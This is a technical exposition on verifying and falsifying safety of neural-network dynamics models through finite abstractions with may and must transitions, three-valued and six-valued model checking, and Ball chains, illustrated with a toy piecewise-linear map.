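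Other boundary errors are more serious. Peper and colleagues use cells that include their lower edges and exclude their upper ones. Taken literally, their formula also excludes the upper edge of the last cell, so a state exactly on the upper limit of the state space belongs to no cell. The toy partition avoids this by including 4 in D. If neighboring cells are both closed, a state on the shared edge belongs to both, and a forward must transition into one of them no longer rules out a real step into the other. To handle these cases, the overlap test can treat all of b's edges as part of b, while the containment test includes only the edges that belong to b.

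A proof in real arithmetic may not hold for a program that rounds. In real arithmetic, no state in [0, 0.8) steps into B. But 32-bit arithmetic stores the weight 0.6 as about 0.600000024, and a program that evaluates the toy map in this format sends the two largest 32-bit numbers below 0.8 to exactly 1, which is in B. A graph without the arrow to B would therefore be wrong for the program, even though it is correct for the mathematical function.

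The remedy is to widen every enclosure by a bound on the rounding error before testing it. A margin of one millionth is ample for this piece of A. The bound has to allow for the order in which the hardware adds the terms, because a different order can change the last digits. Running the actual program on the stored number is enough to check a witness. The solver's boundary solution for the arrow from B to D, 1.9125, barely passes this test. The nearest 32-bit number steps to about 3.0000002, and the next 32-bit number below it steps to less than 3.

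### How many samples a witness takes

If a fraction p of a cell takes an arrow, n independent uniform samples from the cell all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the effort needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one witness:

| Arrow | Fraction p | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| B → B | 0.6625 | 3 |
| B → C | 0.25 | 11 |
| A → B | 0.2 | 14 |
| B → D | 0.0875 | 33 |
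| a rare arrow | 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million |

For small p the number is close to 3/p. In several dimensions, p can easily be very small. If a state takes an arrow only when each of six variables is in the top tenth of its range within the cell, p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Sampling cell by cell lets the builder concentrate on transitions that still lack a witness. Peper and colleagues draw states from the whole state space and give a formula for the probability that N draws find every transition. For the toy map, finding all seven with 95 percent probability takes 137 draws, mainly because only 2.2 percent of the state space steps from B to D. They note that the formula requires the fraction of the state space that takes each transition, which is unknown in advance, so in practice one settles for a probabilistic bound on the total share of missed transitions.

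A gradient-guided search for a witness measures how far f(x) is from b, computes which direction to move x to reduce that distance, and takes a step within the cell. For the arrow from B to D, it could start at x = 1.7, where f(x) is 2.15, which is 0.85 short of D. The slope there is 4, so moving x by 0.85/4 gives 1.9125, which the map sends to the edge of D. From 1.2, the slope is only 0.5 and the computed move would leave B, but stopping just short of 2 also gives a witness. Because the map rises throughout B, the search succeeds from any starting point in B, even if the unsafe strip is a millionth of the cell.

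Gradient search depends on a slope that leads toward the target. On C the toy map is flat, so gradients give no direction. If the network had a dip there one millionth as wide as C, gradients outside the dip would still be zero, and finding it would again take about three million random starts. If 33 uniform samples all miss, either p is below 0.0875 or an event with a probability of less than 5 percent has occurred. A failed gradient search gives no such bound on p, because it does not sample the cell uniformly.

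*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes falsification as differing from verification by a single negation, but as easier because the search can stop at the first solution. It lists search methods including stochastic optimization, reinforcement learning, and newer methods that try to trigger as many of the network's activation patterns as possible. These methods look for whole runs that violate a specification. Finding a witness for one transition is a smaller problem, since the search covers only one cell and one step.

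### A handwriting model cut into cells

The handwriting study by Yang and colleagues illustrates part of the procedure on trained networks. They trained models for two of the 30 shapes in a public collection of handwriting movements, an angle and the letter P. Each network has 20 relu neurons. The working region runs from the smallest to the largest values in the data.

They let sampled data determine the cells. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the longest side, cuts it in half, and measures how evenly the cut divides the sampled states in it. If the two halves contain fractions q and 1 − q of the samples, the gain in entropy is

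q·log₂(1/q) + (1 − q)·log₂(1/(1 − q)).

An even division gains one bit, a 90–10 division 0.47 bits and a 99–1 division 0.08 bits. The algorithm keeps a cut if the gain reaches a threshold, and it stops when the cells are short enough. The paper gives the threshold as 4 × e⁻². If e is Euler's number, the threshold is 0.54 and the algorithm rejects a 90–10 cut. If e⁻² means 10⁻², the threshold is 0.04 and the algorithm accepts even a 99–1 cut. With 20 randomly generated traces, the algorithm produced 28 cells for the angle and 27 for the letter P.

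This puts small cells where the data are dense and large cells where they are sparse. The result is easy to interpret, but the cuts don't follow the edges of an unsafe set or the places where the network's behavior changes. Large cells tend to have large images, which are unlikely to fit inside a single cell, so forward must transitions will be rarest where the data are sparsest.

Yang and colleagues' method of drawing arrows matches the first two steps of the labeling procedure. They did not label forward must transitions, although their proposition on model error already relies on an enclosure that lies inside its target cell. They also did not attach witnesses to the arrows.

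They then checked three formulas in computation tree logic, a language for statements about some or all paths through a graph. All three came out true:

- In the angle model, some path leads from the start cell to cell 12.
- In the angle model, every path from the start cell goes to cell 25 next.
- In the letter model, some path goes from cell 4 to cell 16 next.

The statements about some path may not hold for the network, because any of the arrows involved could be false. A simulated run from the start cell to cell 12 would confirm the first, and a single state of cell 4 that steps into cell 16 would confirm the third. The statement about every path is stronger, because if the start cell's only arrow leads to cell 25 and the enclosure stays within the working region, then the enclosure lies inside cell 25 and the arrow is a forward must transition. This holds only if Yang and colleagues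 did not delete an arrow from the start cell to itself.

### Deleting arrows from a cell to itself

An arrow from a cell to itself lets a path stay in the cell forever, even if every real run soon leaves. Yang and colleagues want to keep such an arrow only if the cell contains an invariant set, a set of states that runs never leave. To identify cells without one, they assume that a sampled trace has at most n points in any such cell, and they set n to 100.

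The assumption implies that a cell with more than n points of a trace in it contains an invariant set, so its arrow should stay. It does not justify deleting an arrow because all traces are short. That requires the converse, that if a cell contains an invariant set, at least one sampled trace has more than n points in it.

Cell A of the toy map illustrates the case for deletion. No run stays in A longer than the run from 0, which goes to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05. But the converse can fail in two ways. First, the traces may be too short. Runs from over half of B never leave it, but if every trace has 100 points, none can have more than 100 points in B, and the rule deletes an arrow that most of the cell's runs follow forever. Second, the invariant set may be too small to sample. In a cell [1.5, 1.6), the state 1.55 would map to itself, while every other run's distance from 1.55 would quadruple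 at each step. A trace would have to start within about 10⁻⁶¹ of 1.55 to stay for 100 steps. The rule would delete the arrow, and the graph would then imply that every run leaves the cell, which is false for the mathematical function.

A verifier can justify the deletion instead. Peper and colleagues start with the whole cell, enclose its image, keep only the part that falls back into the cell, and repeat. If nothing remains after k rounds, every run leaves the cell within k steps. For A, the remaining sets are [0.6, 1), then [0.9, 1), then nothing, so the arrow can be deleted. For B, the sets shrink toward [1.2, 2) but never become empty, so the method keeps the arrow. For [1.5, 1.6), the first round returns the whole cell, so the method keeps that arrow too. Peper and colleagues also give a version that uses sampled runs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

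Deleting a cell's arrow to itself changes the meaning of "next", even when the deletion is justified. Without that arrow, A's only arrow leads to B, so a model checker would wrongly confirm that every state in A is in B one step later. State 0, for example, moves to 0.6, which is still in A. The modified graph reliably shows the order in which runs visit cells, but not how many steps they take. The same caution applies to the handwriting formula about cell 25, which Yang and colleagues read as a statement about the next cell that a trace enters.

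### Combining the verifier and the falsifier

Recent systems combine a verifier and a falsifier for whole runs or for sets of states, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine them for the individual transitions of a neural dynamics model.

*RampoNN* (2025) comes closest. It trains a network to imitate a physical system and bounds a score that is positive for safe behavior and negative for unsafe behavior. If the bounds for a region of states lie on both sides of zero, the region is uncertain and needs further investigation. The falsifier skips regions that are provably safe. This resembles the labeling procedure, but uses a region's trajectories instead of a cell's arrows. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searches for violations on a network that stands in for the real system, then simulates each candidate on the original model. If a candidate is spurious,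 the method excludes it and searches again.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) work backward from a target set in systems with neural network controllers. They distinguish states that may reach the target under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance, and compute over- and under-approximations of such sets. Without disturbances, the two sets are the same because each state has only one successor. The method works directly on sets and builds no finite graph.

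*Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010), an older precedent from software verification, computes may and must information together for each procedure of a program. Its "must" refers to facts that are true of some executions, which corresponds to a witnessed transition rather than a forward must transition.

In *Testing, Abstraction, Theorem Proving*, Yorsh, Ball and Sagiv (2006) alternate between testing and theorem proving, using the results of each to direct the other. They run a program on a few tests and record the abstract states that the tests visit. A theorem prover then checks whether any step leads out of the visited set. If one does, the prover supplies a concrete state outside the set, and testing continues from there, even though the program might never reach that state from its real starting points.

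The same exchange would work for the arrows out of a cell, given a complete verifier. The sample 1.2 in B steps to itself, so it is a witness for the arrow from B to B. A query for a state of B that steps outside B might return 1.7, which steps into C. A second query, for a state of B that steps outside both B and C, might return 1.95, which steps into D. A third, for a state of B that steps outside all three cells, has no solution. Every real arrow out of B now has a witness, and the verifier has excluded every other arrow. A cell with five real arrows would need at most six queries, even in a graph with 1,000 cells. This follows from the definitions, but whether it is practical for a trained dynamics model depends on how long each query takes.

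## Three-valued model checking of safety

A model checker is a program that computes whether a graph has a given property. On a graph with may and must transitions, it can return true, false or unknown, and a result of true or false also applies to the network. Checking safety takes two searches of the graph.

### Kleene's logic and the rule for successors

The rules for combining the three truth values come from the logician Stephen Kleene. "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and unknown otherwise. "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and unknown otherwise. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. A result of true or false therefore stays the same whether an unknown part turns out to be true or false.

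A property of a system that moves also has to refer to the next step. Godefroid gives the following rule for the value of "all immediate successors satisfy φ" at a cell a:

- It is true if φ is true at every cell to which a has a may transition.
- It is false if φ is false at some cell to which a has a forward must transition.
- Otherwise it is unknown.

The model checker has to account for every real step before it answers "true", so it uses the may transitions, the only ones certain to include them all. To answer "false", it needs a step that every state of the cell takes, which only a forward must transition guarantees.

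In the toy map, the property "the next state is not in D" is true at A, because A's may transitions lead only to A and B. It is false at C, because C has a forward must transition to D. It is unknown at B, because B has a may transition to D that is not a forward must transition.

### Safety as two graph searches

The property "never D" holds at a state if the state is not in D and "never D" holds at its successor. Applying the successor rule over and over makes "false" spread backward from D along forward must transitions. A cell gets "true" only if no path of may transitions leads from it to D. This gives a short algorithm:

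1. May search: start from the unsafe cells, follow may transitions backward, and mark every cell reached.
2. Must search: start from the unsafe cells again, follow only forward must transitions backward, and mark every cell reached.
3. Answer "true" for each cell that the may search left unmarked, "false" for each cell that the must search marked, and "unknown" for the rest.

No cell can receive both definite answers, because every forward must transition is also a may transition.

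In the toy map, the may search starts from D and marks B and C, which both have arrows into D. It then marks A, which has an arrow into B. Every cell is now marked, so no verdict is "true". The must search starts from D, marks C and stops, because no forward must transition leads into C from another cell. The verdict is "false" for C and D and "unknown" for A and B.

A is safe, but its verdict is unknown because of the false alarm through B. B's verdict is unknown because B contains both safe and unsafe states, so neither definite verdict would be correct for the whole cell. Splitting B could give definite verdicts for A and part of B.

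A verdict of "false" is also stronger than the everyday "this cell isn't safe", because it means that every state of the cell fails. The run from 1.95 into D shows that some state of B fails. The three values can't express this existential refutation, but Ball and colleagues use a six-valued logic that can.

The algorithm needs one adjustment when the unsafe set is not a union of cells. If the unsafe set were [3.5, 4], only half of D would be unsafe. The may search would have to start from D because D contains unsafe states, but the must search couldn't start there because D also contains safe states. All four verdicts would then become unknown, even though every state of C would have a safe run that stays at 3.35 after the first step.

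### Why definite verdicts carry over

Suppose that the graph has a may transition wherever the network has a real step, that every forward must transition is correct, and that each cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The preservation theorem for safety then has two halves:

- If the verdict for a cell is true, no run from any state in the cell ever enters the unsafe set.
- If the verdict for a cell is false, the run from every state in the cell enters the unsafe set.

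To prove the "true" half, we take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … from a state in the cell and list the cell containing each state. Each step of the run is a transition in the model, so the graph has a may transition from each listed cell to the next. If some state xₖ were unsafe, the list up to its cell would be a path of may transitions to an unsafe cell. The may search would then have marked the starting cell, and the verdict would not be "true".

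For the "false" half, the must search marked the cell c₀, so a path of forward must transitions c₀ → c₁ → … → cₖ leads from it to an unsafe cell cₖ. Every state of c₀ steps into c₁, so any state x₀ in c₀ has its successor x₁ in c₁. The same argument applied to x₁ puts x₂ in c₂, and after k steps the run is in cₖ. The argument holds wherever in c₁ the run lands, which would not be true for a chain of witnessed transitions.

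A "false" verdict also limits how long the failure takes. A shortest path visits no cell twice, so in a graph with N cells every run from a refuted cell enters the unsafe set within N − 1 steps. A tester needs to run the network for at most that many steps to see the failure.

The preservation result for safety is a special case of the one Godefroid states for the propositional μ-calculus, a logic that can express repetition and mix statements about all paths with statements about some path. The proof relies on the fact that replacing an unknown input with true or false never changes a definite output of Kleene's rules.

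### Two runs of an ordinary model checker

An ordinary model checker handles only one kind of transition and two truth values, but running it twice gives the three-valued answer. The pessimistic run uses all the may transitions and treats cells whose safety is unknown as unsafe. The optimistic run uses only the forward must transitions and treats those cells as safe. The verdict is true if the property holds in the pessimistic run, false if it fails in the optimistic run, and unknown otherwise.

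For "never D", the pessimistic run is the may search and the optimistic run is the must search. In the optimistic run, A and B have no outgoing arrows. Some model checkers reject such dead ends, but adding an arrow from each dead end to itself fixes this and cannot create a path to D.

A property may use the same label both with and without negation, as in "x is odd, or x is not odd and y is even". A pessimistic run must then treat both an unknown "odd" and an unknown "not odd" as false. Godefroid handles this by rewriting the formula so that negation applies only to labels and introducing a separate label for each negated one.

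His recipe can give a wrong answer when the may and must transitions differ and the property requires a certain kind of successor to exist. For example, the pessimistic run would evaluate "some successor is in D" as true at B because B has a may transition to D, but the state 1 in B steps to 1.1, which is outside D. For such properties, the pessimistic run has to use must transitions and the optimistic run has to use may transitions. Plain safety concerns all successors, so the recipe works for it unchanged.

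Building the two graphs takes time proportional to the size of the original, so three-valued model checking has the same complexity as ordinary model checking. For 1,000 cells, each search covers at most a million arrows. For a neural dynamics model, the enclosures and queries that produce the arrows are therefore likely to take almost all the computing time.

### Thorough semantics and generalized model checking

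Kleene's rules sometimes give "unknown" when the graph contains enough information for a definite answer. If p is unknown, "p or not p" is unknown too, although it is true whether p is true or false. The rules evaluate each part of a formula separately, without accounting for the connection between the parts.

The thorough semantics avoids this by considering every completion of the graph, meaning every fully specified system that the graph correctly abstracts. A formula is true if it holds in all completions, false if it fails in all of them, and unknown otherwise. Generalized model checking decides whether at least one completion satisfies a given formula. Applying it to the formula and to its negation determines the thorough value.

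Godefroid illustrates the gain with a short program. It sets x to 1 and y to 0, then sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), where f is an unknown function. After this step x is even, but y may be odd or even. The property requires that y is odd after one step and that x is odd or y is even at every moment. Under Kleene's rules both parts are unknown, so the whole property is too. Yet it must be false, because an odd y violates the second part and an even y violates the first.

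The extra precision can take much more computing time. Godefroid's survey lists the worst-case complexity in the size of the formula:

| Logic | Generalized model checking | Satisfiability | Model checking, two- or three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | NP-complete | NP-complete | linear |
| Propositional modal logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | linear |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | linear |
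| μ-calculus | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | NP ∩ co-NP |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Propositional modal logic adds the successor rule to "and" and "not". CTL is the computation tree logic that Yang and colleagues used for their handwriting models. LTL describes single runs with words such as "always" and "eventually". Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any system satisfies a formula. The table includes it because generalized model checking becomes satisfiability when everything in the graph is unknown. EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems take doubly exponential time.

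These figures are less of a concern for a graph of a network, because the formula is short and the graph is large. Generalized model checking takes time quadratic in the size of the graph for CTL, and linear for safety properties in LTL. Godefroid therefore proposes running the three-valued check first, trying generalized model checking only if the answer is unknown, and refining the abstraction only if the answer is still unknown.

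For plain safety, the thorough check gives the same verdict as the ordinary three-valued check. If the ordinary verdict for a cell is unknown, a path leads from the cell to the unsafe set in the completion that makes every may transition real, but not in the completion that keeps only the must transitions. Because these completions disagree, the thorough verdict is also unknown. This agrees with a general criterion that Godefroid reports from his work with Huth, by which the two methods give the same answer whenever no label occurs both plainly and negated in the formula. "Never D" meets this criterion because it contains only one label, which occurs once.

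The completion that keeps only must transitions has states without successors, which never occur in a network. Requiring each state to have exactly one successor would exclude this completion and make the verdict definite for some cells. For example, an extra cell [1.7, 2) has the image [2.15, 3.35), which lies partly in C and partly in D. The cell has no forward must transition to either, yet all its runs reach D. The verdict for A and B would stay indefinite, because a system in which every state of A stays in A and every state of B stays in B also fits the four-cell graph.

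### Hybrid automata

One abstraction can also give both proofs and refutations in continuous time. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes. In each mode the variables follow a differential equation, and under given conditions the system can jump to another mode and reset them. Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is undecidable in general. In *Successive Abstractions of Hybrid Automata for Monotonic CTL Model Checking*, Gentilini, Schneider and Mishra (2007) point out that earlier methods either over-approximated the reachable states, which can prove safety, or explored a bounded part of them, which can refute it. They wanted one sequence of abstractions that could do both.

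These abstractions group states by how long they can match each other's behavior, rather than using separate may and must transitions. At level 0, two states belong to the same class if they have the same labels and can match each other's continuous motion. At level n, they must also be in the same class at level n − 1, and whenever one can jump, the other must be able to make the same jump and land in the same class of level n − 1. Two states in the same class at level n can therefore match each other's runs for n jumps.

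A proof of safety considers all paths through the graph of classes, however long. A refutation may use only a path with at most n jumps, because every state in the class is guaranteed to be able to follow it only for that long. Each jump is in effect a forward must transition into a class one level coarser. Again, if the three-valued check finds a CTL formula true or false on the abstraction, the formula has the same value on the hybrid automaton. Gentilini and colleagues omit the operator "next" from CTL, since in continuous time no state comes directly after another.

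They also prove that a definite verdict at one level holds at all later levels, and give an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the abstraction times the length of the formula. The abstractions are finite at every level for a broad class of hybrid automata, and computable if polynomial formulas describe all the sets, resets and motions.

A network built from ReLU units belongs to that class by definition, because it can be described as an automaton with a single mode, no continuous motion, and the network as the reset that each jump applies. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments with networks. The number of linear pieces in a large network could make the classes impossible to compute in practice.

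The toy map is small enough to try. Start with two classes, D and everything else. Level 1 separates the states that enter D in one step, so [0, 3) splits into [0, 1.9125) and [1.9125, 3), and the verdict for the upper part is false. Level 2 splits [0, 1.9125) at 1.640625, because the states from there upward enter D in two steps. At level n, the class that remains unknown is

[0, 1.55 + 0.3625/4ⁿ⁻¹).

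By level 5, the lowest class ends at about 1.5514, so the method refutes nearly every unsafe state after a few levels. But it never proves any state safe, because the lowest class always includes a few states just above 1.55. Cell A lies in this class at every level.

### Avoiding must transitions altogether

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, argue that separate may and must transitions make three-valued tools needlessly complicated. Their main complaint is that splitting cells can lose a verdict. For example, a cell [1.9125, 2) in the toy map would have a forward must transition to D, since its image is [3, 3.35). Splitting D at 3.2 would remove this transition, because the image would straddle the cut, although the network had not changed. Other researchers have fixed this with richer graphs, including some with hyper-must transitions, but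 these need specialized semantics. Onderka and Ratschan suspect that this complexity explains why so few tools are available. They name only Yasm, a model checker for software.

The framework simulates forward from the initial state. States and inputs consist of bits, and each bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means that the value could be either. At first all inputs are X. A set of states and a set of inputs together lead to one successor set, which contains every possible next state. Every state in the starting set therefore has a transition into the successor set, and together the transitions include every real step. In the terms used here, each may transition is also a forward must transition, so one kind of transition is enough. The uncertainty is instead in the labels, because a set can contain both states where a label is true and states where it is false.

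When a verdict is unknown, the framework splits an input into the cases 0 and 1 and simulates again. It can also replace a successor set with a larger, less precise one to keep the graph small. Onderka and Ratschan prove that, under simple conditions, verdicts are correct, refinement preserves definite verdicts, and the procedure eventually reaches a definite verdict.

They illustrate it with an aircraft landing gear controller with eight three-bit states. The first bit is 0 if the gear is extended and 1 if it is retracted. If the controller loses power in flight and restarts in state 000 while the lever is set to "retract", it moves to 011 and then 111, and the gear can never extend again unless someone restarts the controller. They check whether every reachable state has some path to an extended gear. Splitting only the first input was enough to refute this property, on a graph with five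 abstract states. In their example of splitting states instead, the final graph had seven abstract states, nearly as many as the controller's eight. They caution that the saving depends on choosing the right input to split and the right sets to enlarge.

The usual method of refining a may graph using spurious counterexamples cannot check this property, because it concerns whether a path exists from every reachable state. Onderka and Ratschan's tool, machine-check, found a real bug in a machine-code program using a property of this kind. They report that the tool also limited the exponential growth in the number of states on synthetic test automata. The usual method can check plain safety, however, so the wider range of properties that three-valued model checking covers is no advantage there.

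Onderka's dissertation (2024) describes how machine-check automatically converts systems written in the programming language Rust into a form it can verify. Version 0.6.0, released by August 2025, extended the supported properties to the μ-calculus. The documentation's example is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one whenever an input is 1, and returns to 0 on reaching 157. The tool proved that the counter stays below 157 and refuted the claim that it stays below 156. The proof took 157 refinements and ended with 157 states, as many as the counter has values, so the abstraction appears to have reduced the state space only by ignoring a large unused block of memory in the same system. According to the documentation, the tool is still in development and likely to contain bugs. The changelog for version 0.4.0 includes a fix for monotonicity, the property that definite verdicts survive refinement.

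The tool is meant for machine code and hardware, but forward simulation with adjustable sets also works on the toy map. We start with all of A and enlarge its image, [0.6, 1.1), to [0.6, 1.2). The image of this larger interval is [0.9, 1.2), which lies inside it, so we can enlarge that image to the same interval and stop. The graph has one arrow from A to [0.6, 1.2) and one from [0.6, 1.2) to itself. Neither set meets D, so A is safe, which we could not prove with the four-cell graph.

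The proof depends on how far one enlarges the set. Any upper end from 1.2 to 1.55 works, but [0.6, 1.6) does not, because its image extends to 1.75. A network without control inputs has no inputs to split, but Onderka and Ratschan's treatment of systems with several initial states offers a substitute. It adds an artificial first state whose successors are the real initial states, so splitting the input at that first step amounts to splitting the initial set. If we split B at 1.5, the lower half, [1, 1.5), is safe because its image is [1.1, 1.35), while the upper half stays unknown because it contains both safe and unsafe states.

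## Which chains of abstract transitions are real runs

Two abstract transitions can each be real without forming a real run. In the false alarm from A through B to D, the samples 0.9 → 1.05 and 1.95 → 3.15 confirm both arrows, yet no run from A ever reaches D. More samples don't help, because a sample of the first arrow never ends at a state of B where a sample of the second begins.

A path of witnessed transitions is therefore not enough to refute safety. But some paths do guarantee a run, and must transitions let us recognize them from the graph alone.

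### Ball's chain theorem

Bride and colleagues credit Thomas Ball with proving, in 2004, that a path through the graph always contains a concrete run if its arrows come in this order:

1. any number of backward must transitions, or none
2. at most one other real transition
3. any number of forward must transitions, or none

Such a path is called a Ball chain. The proof starts in the middle and works outward. Suppose the path visits the cells a₀, a₁, …, aₖ and its middle step goes from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁. Since this step is real, some state x in aᵢ has its successor f(x) in aᵢ₊₁.

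- Going forward, every state of aᵢ₊₁ steps into aᵢ₊₂, so f(x) does too. The same argument applies to each later cell, and the run reaches aₖ.
- Going backward, every state of aᵢ has a predecessor in aᵢ₋₁, so x has one. That predecessor has a predecessor in aᵢ₋₂, and so on back to a₀.

The two halves meet at x and form one run from a₀ to aₖ. If the path has no middle step, any state of the cell where the backward and forward must transitions meet can serve as x.

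The order of must transitions matters, because a forward one followed by a backward one may not correspond to a real run. Suppose we split off the cell [0.8, 1) from A. Its image is [1, 1.1), so it has a forward must transition to B, and B has a backward must transition to C. Both transitions are correct, but no run from [0.8, 1) ever reaches C. Together they don't guarantee that runs from [0.8, 1) arrive in the part of B where runs to C start.

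The middle step of a Ball chain needs a witness, a concrete state that makes the transition. Bride and colleagues can allow any may transition there because theirs are always real, but a network's may transitions might not be. For example, the least informative graph of the toy map has all sixteen arrows, including one from A to D. If that arrow counted as a middle step, it would form a Ball chain by itself and wrongly refute the safety of A. Requiring a sampled state of A that steps into D prevents this mistake, because no such state exists.

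### Refuting the safety of B

The toy graph has a backward must transition from B to C and a forward must transition from C to D. Together they form a Ball chain, so if B is the initial set, the model is unsafe. To find a run, we can pick any state of C, such as 2.15, and solve 4x − 4.65 = 2.15 to get its predecessor 1.7. The run is

1.7 → 2.15 → 3.35.

For a larger relu network, a solver can find each predecessor by searching the previous cell for a state with the required output. The theorem is about the mathematical function, and rounding in the actual program can invalidate a backward must transition, so it is worth running the program from the starting state to check. In this example, the run passes well inside C and D, so rounding makes no difference.

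This refutation doesn't need the backward must transition. The sample 1.7 is a witness for the step from B to C, and one witnessed step followed by forward must transitions is already a Ball chain. Backward must transitions are useful when a path has two steps that only some states take. Consider the cells P = [1.6, 1.7) and Q = [1.8, 2). Only part of P steps into Q, and only part of Q steps into D. The samples 1.62 → 1.83 and 1.95 → 3.15 confirm the two steps, but they don't form a run because the first ends at 1.83 and the second starts at 1.95. But the image of P is [1.75, 2.15), which covers Q, so the transition from P to Q is a backward must transition. The state 1.95 therefore has a predecessor in P, namely 1.65, which gives the run 1.65 → 1.95 → 3.15.

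The first cell of the chain must lie inside the initial set, because the backward half of the proof gives no control over where in that cell the run starts. For example, the initial set [1, 1.5] overlaps B, but all runs from B to C start at 1.6625 or above, and the initial set is safe. If the chain begins with its witnessed step, only the witness needs to be an initial state.

Ball also defined the set of cells that such chains can reach, as Bride and colleagues explain in an extended version of their paper. Computing it takes three steps:

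1. Start from the cells inside the initial set and follow backward must transitions.
2. Add every cell that one real transition reaches from the cells found so far.
3. Follow forward must transitions from all of these cells.

If the search finds an unsafe cell, the model is unsafe. From B, step 1 finds B and C, and step 2 adds D. From A, step 1 finds only A, step 2 adds B, and step 3 adds nothing because B has no forward must transitions. The search takes about as long as the two searches of three-valued model checking.

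Bride and colleagues point out that an abstract initial state may also contain states that are not initial. They therefore computed the set of states the model can reach within n events and added it to the graph as a new starting cell. A chain from this cell can always be traced back to a true initial state. They tried this on a car windshield wiper model with 15 variables and 25 events. Their abstraction had 12 abstract states and 136 may transitions, of which 44 were also forward must transitions and 26 also backward must transitions. Exploring three events deep took almost 18 minutes and produced 92 tests. The tests covered eight of the abstract states, and the other four were unreachable.

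The exploration takes time exponential in n. For a network, an inner approximation of the states reached after a few steps could serve as the new starting cell, because every state in it can be reached from an initial state. This follows from the definitions, but Bride and colleagues worked only with event systems.

### Six truth values

Three-valued model checking gives "unknown" for both A and B, although the chain theorem proves that B contains an unsafe state. Ball and colleagues record such partial results with three additional truth values. The longer version of their paper explains that it would be ideal to know how many states of a cell satisfy a property and how many violate it, but that exact counts would lose most of the savings from abstraction. They therefore record only whether each count is known to be all of the states, at least one, or neither.

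| Value | What it asserts about a cell | Cells with this value for "never D" |
|---|---|---|
| true | every state satisfies the property | none |
| false | every state violates it | C, D |
| existentially true | at least one state satisfies it | none |
| existentially false | at least one state violates it | none |
| mixed | at least one state satisfies it and at least one violates it | B |
| unknown | nothing | A |

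The new values spread along backward must transitions. The property "all immediate successors satisfy φ" is existentially false at a cell a if a has a backward must transition to a cell b where φ is false, existentially false or mixed. In each case, some state of b violates φ and has a predecessor in a. Since "never D" is false at C, it is existentially false at B.

This rule can't show that B is mixed, because it produces only violations. We also need a safe state in B, such as any state in its lower half, [1, 1.5). B is therefore both existentially true and existentially false, which makes it mixed. This is more informative than "unknown", because it means we can get definite verdicts only by splitting B, however much we improve the verifier.

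For networks, the chain theorem suggests a further rule that needs only samples. If some state of cell a steps into a cell where "never D" is false, then "never D" is existentially false at a. The sample 1.7 → 2.15 steps from B into C, where every state fails "never D", so this one sample is enough to apply the rule to B.

Existential values lose information when combined. If φ and ψ are both existentially true at a cell, "φ and ψ" is unknown, because different states may satisfy φ and ψ. The two samples on the path from A to D fail to combine for a similar reason. But if φ is existentially false, "φ and ψ" is at least existentially false whatever the value of ψ.

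Ball and colleagues claim that the six values have their intended meanings for every formula of the μ-calculus. With infinitely many states, this is false for some properties of infinite runs. For example, the cell (1.55, 2), which excludes 1.55 itself, has the image (1.55, 3.35). The image covers the whole cell, so the cell has a backward must transition to itself. The rules then make "some run stays in this cell forever" existentially true. For any number n, some run stays in the cell for n steps, but every run eventually leaves because its distance from 1.55 quadruples at each step. Refuting a safety property avoids this problem because it requires only a finite run.

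### Restricting a must transition to part of a cell

Most transitions in a coarse graph are neither forward nor backward must transitions, so Ball chains are often short. Ball and colleagues get more out of the same graph by restricting a must transition to the states that satisfy a predicate θ:

- A forward must transition from a to b restricted to θ means that every state of a that satisfies θ has a successor in b.
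- A backward must transition from a to b restricted to θ means that every state of b that satisfies θ has a predecessor in a.

Their Theorem 3 gives a suitable predicate for every transition. In a deterministic model, the predicate for a forward must transition describes the preimage of b, the set of states that step into b. The predicate for a backward must transition describes the image f(a). They also prove that no weaker predicate would work, so these are the largest possible sets.

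Theorem 4 extends the chain theorem. Suppose a path consists of backward must transitions, then a backward must transition into a cell c restricted to θ₁, then a forward must transition out of c restricted to θ₂, and then ordinary forward must transitions. The path contains a real run if at least one state of c satisfies both θ₁ and θ₂. That state has a predecessor in the previous cell because it satisfies θ₁, and a successor in the next cell because it satisfies θ₂.

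One example is a short program with an integer x. If x is below 6, the program adds 3, and if the result is above 7, it subtracts 3. The abstraction records only whether x < 6 and whether x > 7. A path from "below 6" to "above 7" and back to "below 6" consists of two may transitions, so the original chain theorem doesn't apply. But every state above 7 and below 9 has a predecessor below 6 and also steps back below 6. The only such state is 8, which gives the run 5 → 8 → 5.

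In the toy map, this removes the need for the extra cells P and Q. For the path from B to B to D, the states of B with a predecessor in B are [1.1, 2), and the states of B that step into D are [1.9125, 2). The state 1.95 is in both sets, which again gives the run 1.65 → 1.95 → 3.15. For the path from A to B to D, the sets are [1, 1.1) and [1.9125, 2). Both sets are exact and they don't overlap, so no run follows that path.

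The longer version of the paper extends this test to paths of any length. For a path a₁, …, aₙ, let θᵢ be the set of states in aᵢ that a run along the path from a₁ can reach, and let ξᵢ be the set of states in aᵢ from which a run can follow the rest of the path. Both can be computed one step at a time:

- θ₁ = a₁ and θᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ₊₁ ∩ f(θᵢ)
- ξₙ = aₙ and ξᵢ = aᵢ ∩ f⁻¹(ξᵢ₊₁)

Here f⁻¹ stands for the preimage. The path contains a real run exactly when θᵢ and ξᵢ overlap at some position i, in which case they overlap at every position. One can therefore work inward from both ends of the path and compare the two sets at whichever position the computations meet.

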